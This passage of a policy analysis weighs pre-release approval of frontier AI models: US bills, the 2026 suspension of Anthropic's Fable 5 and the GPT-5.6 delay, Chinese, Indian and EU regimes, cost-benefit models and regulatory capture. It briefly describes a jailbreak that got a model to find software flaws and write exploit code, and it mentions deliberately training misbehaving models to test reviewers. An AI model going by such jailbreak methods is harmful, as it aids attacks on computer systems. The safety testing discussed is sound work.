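| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary must show an imminent catastrophic risk | The model goes on sale |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department must persuade a judge | The model goes on sale |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security must determine that an incident has occurred | The model stays on sale |
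| Sanders-Casar | Congress must create an agency | Development stays paused |

None of the AI proposals is pre-approval, strictly defined, because none requires an official to approve a model before its release. Gottheimer's bill comes closest, since the NSA would examine each covered model first and could delay its release for up to 60 days. Congress could turn the bill into full pre-approval by deleting the provision that permits release after a missed deadline. The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft and the Kill Switch Act would create stop orders of different strengths.

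A stop order can still work much like approval if officials see the evidence early. Suppose Commerce received an evaluator's report two weeks before every release and routinely issued provisional orders against models that worried officials. Developers would start asking the department informally whether it objected, and would probably wait for an answer. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, the Secretary would need enough evidence to defend each order and could not hold a model back merely because the company's tests were poor, whereas drug law allows refusal on that ground alone.

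The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed, as in the example, because the procedures then lead to different decisions. If tests showed that a model was harmless, it would reach the market under nearly every procedure here. If they showed that it could shut down a national power grid on request, a judge would probably uphold an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary. Mixed evidence is likely to be common because AI tests are often too easy, too short or too unlike real use.

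Some models would be misjudged whether the burden of proof fell on the developer or the regulator. The case for putting it on the developer is stronger when the possible harm is large and irreversible, as with an open release of a model that can help make weapons. It is weaker for a small update to a hosted model, which the company could withdraw the same day.

### Who could hold the power

The proposals give the main role to four different departments or agencies. The NSA knows more about hacking than any other public body, and its staff can work with classified tests. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

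But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might want to keep a capable model, or the software flaws the model found, for its own use. The agency is used to secrecy, so a developer might never learn exactly why it had to change its model, and the public would learn even less. The bill would also have the NSA examine chemical and biological risks, in which it has no special expertise.

The Commerce Department already has an AI testing centre and deals regularly with the companies, but promoting American industry is also part of its job. The FRONTIER Act would add an Under Secretary for AI Security to the department. The Secretary would have to consult this technical expert before issuing an emergency order but would not need the expert's agreement. The expert could therefore neither block an order nor force the Secretary to issue one. The Act could instead require the Secretary to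 publish the expert's advice whenever the two disagreed.

Homeland Security would act through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which already works with hospitals, water systems and local governments. CISA would be well placed to judge the damage from an attack, but it has less experience testing frontier models, and Gottheimer has questioned whether it has enough staff for its existing duties. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA for fiscal year 2027, about $77 million more than the previous year. The total includes more than $60 million to fill critical positions. The Energy Department, which Hawley and Blumenthal chose, has the national laboratories, with their supercomputers and nuclear weapons scientists, but little experience regulating software.

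A new agency could combine these skills and would have no older mission to distract it, but it would take years to build. Strengthening a testing centre would be quicker. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment. A centre established by statute would be harder for a later administration to close.

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the continuing assessment to the private verification organisations. They would have to show that they are independent of the industry. Commerce would have to revoke an organisation's licence if it passed models that turned out to be unsafe, unless the organisation had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The threat of losing a licence matters more because the organisations would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful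 misconduct. Nobody knows whether enough qualified organisations exist. The bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on their number, capacity and independence.

By a rough calculation, a government reviewer would need about 25 to 50 specialists if five developers each submitted four new or substantially modified models a year and each review occupied 15 specialists for 30 to 60 days. On average, between one and two models would be under review at any time if reviews took 30 days, and just over three if they took 60. If all five developers submitted a model in the same month, the authority would need 75 specialists. It would also need lawyers, security staff and a large amount of computing power.

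Those numbers are small for a federal agency, but the specialists are hard to hire because AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. The reviewers would also need their tests ready before a model arrived. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, and the authority would have at most 30 days for a review. The authority would therefore need a permanent team building new tests, separate from the reviewers.

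## Release controls that already exist

None of these bills is law, but governments already delay, register and restrict AI models, and their record is the best available evidence of what approval would be like. In the summer of 2026, the United States delayed releases by two companies within a month, just after the president signed an order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. China checks AI services before the public can use them. India asked companies to get government permission in 2024 and dropped the request two weeks later. The European Union lets companies release models first and can restrict them afterwards.

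### From Mythos to the June executive order

Donald Trump began his second term by removing federal demands on AI developers, including a Biden-era requirement to give the government safety test results. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Although no law required it to, the company withheld the model from the public and gave it only to selected organisations, to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described how models of this kind pushed the White House towards becoming a gatekeeper.

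On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an executive order for models that might expose computer systems to attack. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying the models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Taken literally, that would put the burden of proof on the developer.

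The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked developers to let the government review models for up to 90 days before release, and that Trump called off its signing in May because he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Just Security attributed the reversal to worries about slowing American firms in their race with China. The final version cut the review to 30 days and added a clause saying that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The Examiner named Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, among those reported to have shaped the new order.

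Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model counts as covered, lend the model to the government, and choose with officials which "trusted partners" get it first. A bank or water company chosen as a partner would have time to repair its systems before criminals could use the same model. The 30 days give officials information and some influence, but they cannot block the release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026) noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but that a company that did so might be less likely to win federal contracts or become a trusted partner.

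### The Anthropic suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of security partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June a letter from the Commerce Department required an export licence for any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, to use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

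The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic wrote the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The evidence turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these findings are right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new. But the government has not published its own evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export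 controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He declined to confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House.

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company put its success rate at over 99 per cent, but admitted that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It is therefore unclear why the old ones had justified a worldwide withdrawal.

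The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had attached conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and the department could restore the restrictions if the company failed to do so. Because the conditions also cover future models, they are closer to a licence for the company than to approval of one product.

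### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce has regularly sent these letters to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment to stop particular sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

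Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis shaky. The department cited a military intelligence rule that covers a short list of countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted all foreigners. It also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. Even if the models are controlled technology, a customer's use of one may not be an export.

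American law treats some transfers within the country as exports. If a company in California shows controlled technical designs to an engineer from abroad, it may count as having exported them to her home country, but only if she actually receives them. A person using Fable receives answers and never sees the model's parameters. Under a 2016 Commerce Department rule, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

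The department's best reply is that enough of a model's answers might amount to a transfer of the technology. In a method called distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay's counter-argument is that the rules don't treat giving an ordinary finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct something like its source code.

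The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it. If courts accept the narrow reading, the government could still stop a developer from sending its weights abroad, but would need another law to stop foreigners in the United States from using a model on the developer's servers. Kessler did not sound worried about this in July, when he said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. He also confirmed that nobody outside Commerce had to review such letters, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications.

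### The GPT-5.6 delay

The government was less strict with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of partners. A source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman the day before, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

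OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) described the vetting as OpenAI sending names and officials sending back comments. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) called this a short-term step and argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from the people who defend computer systems.

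During the preview, CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The model launched publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Neither side announced a change to the model as a condition of release, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra tests found anything. In OpenAI's earlier tests, the model found flaws in the code behind two web browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack.

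A White House official rejected the idea that the government had cleared the model, saying "No such permission is required or granted". That accurately describes the June order. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after Fable went offline, so it would have had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary process. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that the White House said it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents. Companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed the framework with officials on 4 August. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules"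 for such an important technology.

People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the White House framework covered only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it didn't define the last two terms. Models with open weights were exempt. On that description, a model like Amazon's Ergo would escape review. In September, sources told Axios that companies still didn't know how to start the process or who would examine their models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

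There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but they don't justify hiding who decides or what happens to a company that disagrees.

The administration took an even lighter step on 29 September, when six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the president. They promised internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors can report problems, but the accord gives nobody outside a company the power to hold back a model.

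### Approval in disguise, or groundwork for it

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes an FDA for AI, thinks the United States ended up with something worse. Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that the government took models off the market and let them back without anyone knowing why they had been too dangerous or what later made them safe enough. A drug company dealing with the FDA can find out the legal standard, receive reasons tied to specific risks and appeal, and Congress supervises the agency, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Londoño considers the voluntary process a disguised licensing system and wants Congress to replace it with a statute that sets clear limits.

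The events of the summer support his point about standards. His inference that companies refusing the voluntary tests will face retaliation is less convincing, because Anthropic had not refused them. Anthropic says it worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers before the launch on thousands of hours of attacks on Fable's safeguards. Taking part did not protect it, which should worry a company planning a release even more than a penalty for refusing. The comparison also makes the FDA look better than it should, since the agency began publishing its refusal letters only in 2025.

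Just Security's essay on the June order is more hopeful. Its author works for Michael Posner of New York University, who advocates FDA-style review. The essay treats the order's benchmark and threshold as groundwork for a mandatory system, because testers can measure hacking fairly objectively. The remaining step would be to require review above the threshold, which would also bind a reckless developer that would never volunteer.

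The essay appeared before the Fable suspension, which exposed a gap in this plan. The dispute was about whether Fable's safeguards were good enough, which a benchmark of hacking ability can't settle. Nobody disputed that the underlying model could hack. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging safeguards. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

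The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same things. A method that let amateurs attack power grids with one prompt would score high on nearly all the measures. A regulator could publish a scale like this without helping attackers. It would still need to decide what score would prompt it to act, and should probably not leave that decision to the companies whose products it judges.

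### China

Of these systems, only China's works like approval for a large number of products. Under interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The regulator applies that condition even to ordinary chatbots. The law describes the last step as a filing, but a company can't lawfully open the service to the public before completing it. The rules don't apply to internal use or research that never reaches the public.

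The company first tests its model, or hires someone to do it, and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with its training-data rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials then test the model with their own questions before the national office decides.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 set out the tests, and a national standard with much the same approach replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version listed 31 risks in five groups, from content that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The company needed a bank of at least 2,000 questions and had to test the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. Human reviewers had to find at least 90 per cent of the answers acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it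 should decline. It could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a third set, which included ordinary questions about Chinese history and culture, so a company couldn't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

These pass marks are easy to apply but allow many failures. A model that gave 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions would pass the first test. That failure rate may be acceptable for offensive remarks but would be far too high for instructions to make a nerve agent. The list mostly covers what a model says, not what it can help someone do, and it has no test of hacking ability like AISI's.

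The CAC approved its first group of chatbots at the end of August 2023, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, which Baidu had first shown in March. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025. The 446 added in 2025 averaged more than one a day, although many were specialised services and not new frontier models. The regulator does not publish how many applicants it turned away.

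Registration usually takes months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, so staff asked other companies what to change, and the model passed on the second attempt. The published pass marks evidently don't cover everything applicants need to know. Still, Chinese companies have built some of the world's best open-weight models under these rules, which counts against the strongest claim, that any approval system would stop an AI industry from growing. It is weaker evidence about how much approval rules hold back the very best models, since a company can train and improve a model and use it internally before applying.

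### India

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users "under-tested" or unreliable AI models, and to label the models' output as possibly wrong. The advisory came days after a public row over an answer Google's Gemini had given about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The permission requirement lasted two weeks.

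The ministry didn't explain what counted as under-tested, how to apply or how long a decision would take. It also had no clear legal power to license AI models. Founders and investors objected at once. Within days the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the rule was meant for large platforms and not for start-ups, though the text contained no such exemption. A new advisory on 15 March dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling requirement.

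The episode shows how quickly a demand for permission fails when officials announce it before they have a test, an application process or staff. It provides little evidence about whether approval can work, because nobody tried to run an approval process.

### The European Union

A developer doesn't need permission to release a general-purpose model in the EU. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model that carries systemic risk must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its strongest power is to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

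The Commission can first ask the company for documents, and can test the model itself if they aren't enough or if its scientific panel warns of a danger. If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also talk to the company first and make any promises binding. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

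This power resembles the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale, without the approval beforehand. Using it would probably have been slower than Commerce's letter in June, because officials would have had to gather evidence before acting. That requirement also makes it harder to withdraw a model over a minor jailbreak. The Commission has had the power for only four months, so there is little record to judge.

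### How the four compare

| | Published criteria | Delay | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None for the 2026 decisions, and the framework is unpublished | 19 days for Fable 5, 13 for GPT-5.6 | Two companies, June and July 2026 |
| China | A detailed standard with pass marks | Usually months | 748 services registered by the end of 2025 |
| India | None | None that anyone measured | Withdrawn after two weeks |
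| European Union | A legal test for acting after release | None before release | Powers began in August 2026 |

The American delays were the shortest measured, but they are a poor guide to the speed of a permanent system. Senior officials were dealing with one or two companies at a time, and those companies had a strong incentive to send their best engineers. A reviewer with a queue of models would not get the same attention, and small developers couldn't afford to keep staff in Washington. A long queue can lead to waits like China's, though Chinese officials also check political content, which an American authority would have no lawful reason to do.

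Published criteria made refusal easier to predict in China and would limit the Commission in Europe, but neither system yet has a tested standard for the dangers that worried Washington in June. China's pass marks don't measure those dangers. The EU's legal test does cover them, but the Commission and the courts still have to define "serious and substantiated".

None of the four requires permission before a developer uses a new model internally. The closest any government came was Commerce's letter of 12 June, which barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's models because export law applies by nationality. The letter did not stop American employees from using them.

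## What approval would cost, and who would pay

Anthropic's customers went without Fable for 19 days in June, and people outside the government still can't tell what harm, if any, the suspension prevented. An approval law would impose a similar wait, probably a longer one, on every covered model. Whether the law would be worth having depends on how much harm the reviews would prevent, what people would lose by waiting, and how often the authority would wrongly refuse a model.

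### A simple calculation

Call the approval requirement a gate. It is worth having if

*p* · *d* · *H* > *D* + (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B*

The left side is the expected harm that review prevents, which is the chance that a model is harmful (*p*) times the chance that review catches it (*d*) times the harm it would have done (*H*). The right side adds the loss from delay (*D*), which applies to every model, to the expected loss from mistaken refusals. The expected loss from mistaken refusals is the chance that the model is good (1 − *p*) times the chance that the authority refuses it anyway (*f*) times the model's value (*B*).

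Suppose a new model would be worth $3 billion to its developer and users in the year before a better one replaces it. A 60-day review would take up about a sixth of that year and cost them about $0.5 billion. The other figures vary by source.

| | Favourable to the gate | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the model is harmful | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance review catches it | 50% | 20% |
| Harm if released | $100 billion | $20 billion |
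| Chance of refusing a good model | 2% | 10% |
| **Expected harm prevented** | **$1 billion** | **$20 million** |
| Cost of delay | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Expected loss from wrong refusals | $59 million | $299 million |

Pre-approval has a net benefit of about $450 million under the favourable assumptions and a net cost of about $770 million under the unfavourable ones. A sensible person could defend either set. If the other favourable assumptions are held fixed, pre-approval breaks even when the model has a 1.1 per cent chance of being harmful.

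The calculation also suggests that $1 billion of damage, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, is too little to justify holding every model for 60 days. If a model had a 10 per cent chance of doing that much damage and reviewers always caught it, the review would prevent an expected $100 million of harm, but the delay would cost $500 million. Universal approval would be justified only if the disasters it prevented were much larger or the reviews much shorter.

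Some of these terms can be measured. Sales give a rough value for *D* and *B*, though customers often get more from a model than they pay for it. An authority could estimate *d* by training a few models to misbehave and submitting them for review without telling its reviewers. Wrong refusals are harder to count, because a refused model never reaches the customers whose use would have shown it to be harmless.

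Nobody can estimate *p* and *H* for a kind of disaster that has never happened. Suppose someone believes a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying a year of the world's output, which is more than $100 trillion. Even if reviewers caught only one such model in ten, that person would expect review to prevent about $1 billion in harm. Someone who thinks the chance is zero would expect it to prevent none, and better data on sales and delays will not settle their disagreement. Peltzman had decades of prescription data for a similar calculation about drugs, and critics still disputed his estimates of both costs and benefits.

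The formula also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects a review may fix its model beforehand, so a review that never rejected a model could still prevent harm. But *d* should count only the dangers the developer would have missed or ignored without the review.

Delay hurts the developer and its customers, while the harm from a bad release may fall on strangers. An unregulated developer will therefore accept too much risk, and an official deciding on approval will tend to accept too little, as with drugs.

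### When a mistake can't be undone

Besides approving or rejecting each model, a society also chooses how fast to spread a new technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the best-known formal argument for going slowly. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology first where the possible damage is smallest and expand its use as confidence grows.

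Their example assumes a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what each produced. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that grows faster should be adopted more slowly if its possible damage is large compared with output. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also puts most of the benefit far in the future, so a few years' delay makes little difference to the total. When the possible damage is small compared with output, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

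The 40 years come mostly from how slowly people learn in the model. Ten years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one only from 20 to about 13 per cent. People also learn at that rate whether or not anybody uses the technology, an assumption that favours waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society about the dangers, which would justify experiments, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. Their 20 per cent is only illustrative, because they got it by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk.

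Their argument supports what they call a regulatory sandbox, in which low-risk sectors may use the technology freely and high-risk sectors must wait until a set date. Under this approach, an authority might approve a model for tutoring this year and for running power stations much later. The argument does not directly support reviewing each model for 60 days.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) comes closer to a case for pre-approval. It compares pre-approval with a tax on expected harm, which economists often prefer because it leaves the decision to the company. The tax fails when the developer is more optimistic than the public and the government can't observe how optimistic it is. If asked, the developer would pretend to be worried, because worried developers would be taxed less. Making developers pay for damage afterwards doesn't solve the problem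 either, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little and a bankrupt one can't pay.

In their solution, the regulator either approves the model at once or limits it to a test group, then uses the test results to allow a full release or order a withdrawal. An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), found that regulatory approval alone was not enough and combined compulsory testing with liability for damage. The newer proof assumes that the regulator wants what the public wants and that a test release leaves no lasting harm once it ends, so it would not cover open weights.

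The regulator could also set a limit that rises over time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, and recommend a cap on how quickly a developer may scale up. For example, a hosted model might be allowed to serve 10,000 people in its first month and a million in its third, with the regulator raising or freezing the cap as evidence arrived. They prove that the right cap gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company privately knows, provided the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing than the public to take risks. The regulator needs no minimum speed, because a company that goes slower than the cap keeps open the option to stop, which benefits everyone else too.

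### Sixty days in a seven-week race

The objection to delay is that a leading model could be overtaken before it goes on sale. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of AI capability. By that index, 17 models held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. Some of these leads were too small to be statistically certain, and counting only the clear ones would lengthen a few of them. A review under Gottheimer's American AI Security Act could take 60 days, which is longer than the median lead.

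If every developer waits 60 days, the order of release stays the same and each model leads for as long as it would have. Customers get every model two months later. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, so customers would be about 2.3 points behind. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released about eight months apart, was around 8 points.

Unequal waits can change which company releases first. If one company submits a model on 1 March and the NSA extends the review to 60 days, the model goes on sale on 30 April. A rival that submits on 20 March and needs only 30 days can release on 19 April and take the lead. An official's decision to extend a review could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a competitor, so the law should specify when an extension is allowed.

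Delays would also add up if each generation needed approval before internal use. After three generations, a company could be six months behind schedule. Requiring approval only before release would cause a single two-month delay, which reviewers could shorten by starting their tests while the developer was still finishing its safeguards.

New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* quotes Gottheimer as saying that his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation". It also quotes Dario Amodei, who says that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to make AI safer. A 60-day review would not provide that much time, because it would delay releases once and then let competitive development continue at the same speed.

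### Models that never come to the gate

American companies would wait for approval while foreign ones kept releasing models. By Epoch AI's count, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The gap was never less than four months, so a 60-day review would have narrowed the American lead without ending it, but a half-year queue could have ended it.

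A country can also apply its rules to foreign products. The FDA makes Indian and Chinese drug companies meet its standards if they want to sell to Americans, and an AI authority could do the same with any company selling access to its models in the United States. It could do little about model weights that people download for free, although it could forbid American cloud companies from hosting them.

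This makes open models a bigger problem for the gate than foreign companies. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. The favourable column of the table assumes that refusing a harmful model prevents $100 billion of damage. If that damage would have been spread evenly over a year, and an equally capable open model appears after four months, refusal prevents only a third of it. The expected gain falls from $1 billion to about $330 million, and the gate no longer pays for itself.

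Four months can still be valuable if people use them. Software companies could repair flaws the model had found, and laboratories that make DNA to order could tighten their screening. The general index may also be a poor guide to any one danger, since an open model could trail by a year in chemistry and a few weeks in hacking. But a gate that covers only closed models, like the White House framework, can do little more than give people time to prepare.

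### Fixed costs and small developers

A review costs about as much for a small company as for a large one. The June draft of the legislation that became the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If the centre spent it all on 20 reviews a year, each would cost $5 million, close to the FDA's fee for a drug application. Congress could charge developers that amount or have taxpayers cover it. The fee would be trivial for a company that spends billions on AI, but it would take a quarter of the money of a start-up that had raised $20 million, which would also have to pay its staff while it waited.

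Medical devices provide some evidence of how approval burdens new entrants. In a 2017 study of high-risk devices, the economist Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company to enter a new category waited about seven months longer for approval than the second, or 34 per cent. Small firms were less likely to be first. Technical novelty explained little of the difference, but waits became much shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Some of the burden on first entrants therefore came from not knowing what the agency wanted, which the agency could fix by publishing guidelines.

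A 1990 study by the economist L. G. Thomas found that FDA drug regulation after 1962 badly damaged research productivity at smaller companies, while the largest gained sales because they faced less competition. Rules without an approval step can also drive firms out. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and estimated that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new ones. They mainly compared the periods before and after the law, so other changes in the store may explain part of the drop.

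The usual reply is to exempt small developers. Tech Times reported that the June draft's revenue threshold exempted them from its twice-yearly audits, and the FDA waives the fee for a small company's first drug application. Waiving fees and publishing the tests would lower the cost of entry without exempting a small company's dangerous model from review. Most start-ups build products on somebody else's model and would need no approval of their own unless the law counted their changes as a new model.

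### Regulatory capture

When Sam Altman called for licences in 2023, many critics suspected that OpenAI wanted the government to keep out its competitors. The economist George Stigler had argued in 1971 that an industry has more at stake in its regulation than any single voter does, so it works harder to influence the regulator and often ends up with rules that suit it.

American airlines are the classic case. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled domestic services, and granted none. Fares on routes within California, which the board did not control, were a third to a half lower than on comparable routes it regulated. Congress ended the system in 1978.

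The board's job was partly economic, however. It had to ask whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue at hearings that it didn't. A different agency certified that aircraft were safe, and Congress kept that certification when it ended control of routes and fares. An AI law could reduce the danger by forbidding the authority to consider whether the market needs another model.

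Capture can also happen in an agency concerned only with safety. Reviewers depend on the companies for information and may hope to work for them. A 2016 study by Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found that more than half of the cancer-drug reviewers who left the FDA went on to work for or advise drug companies. That alone does not show that their decisions were biased, and an agency that hired nobody with industry experience would struggle to understand the products. The shortage of AI specialists makes the exchange of staff even harder to avoid. Guerreiro and colleagues favour approval but list capture as a significant risk.

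They also describe a result by Steven Callander and Hongyi Li. When companies know more than the regulator about a technology, competition among them makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information, and it approves fewer useful products. A regulator might therefore prefer three large developers to thirty, even if nobody had lobbied it.

Some events of 2026 don't fit well with the suspicion that large firms want licensing to protect themselves. OpenAI objected when the government's vetting of GPT-5.6 looked as if it might become permanent. But a rival can gain from such power as easily as an incumbent. The evidence behind Fable's suspension came from researchers at Amazon, which makes its own models. It is more useful to judge a rule by whether a competent newcomer could meet it than by a company's motive for supporting it.

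### Political favour and punishment

Londoño worries that a president could use approval to punish companies he dislikes. He says the FDA has imposed extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and thinks the temptation would be greater with AI because the product writes and talks. A government that can withhold approval might ask for a model that describes the government more favorably.

In one broadcasting precedent, the threat of losing licences harmed a company even though no official refused to renew them. In September 1972, as *The Washington Post* was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told aides on a White House recording that the paper would have "damnable" problems renewing its television licences. A few months later several groups, some with ties to Nixon, challenged the licences of its two stations in Florida. The company kept both, but its share price fell sharply and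 the defence cost more than $1 million.

The best defence of pre-approval on this point is that the government already has such tools. Londoño himself mentions export controls and the power to designate a company a supply-chain risk. An approval law could at least require written reasons, set deadlines and give companies a quick appeal. It could also give the decision to a board whose members a president can't easily dismiss, although the Supreme Court has been weakening protections against dismissal.

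Approval would still give officials a routine way to pressure companies. Export controls require the government to act against a company, which attracts attention. Under pre-approval, officials could hurt a company by asking for one more test, and outsiders would find it hard to tell spite from caution. Gottheimer's default, which allows release if officials miss the deadline, would limit the delay to 60 days, but without a deadline it could continue indefinitely.

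### The First Amendment

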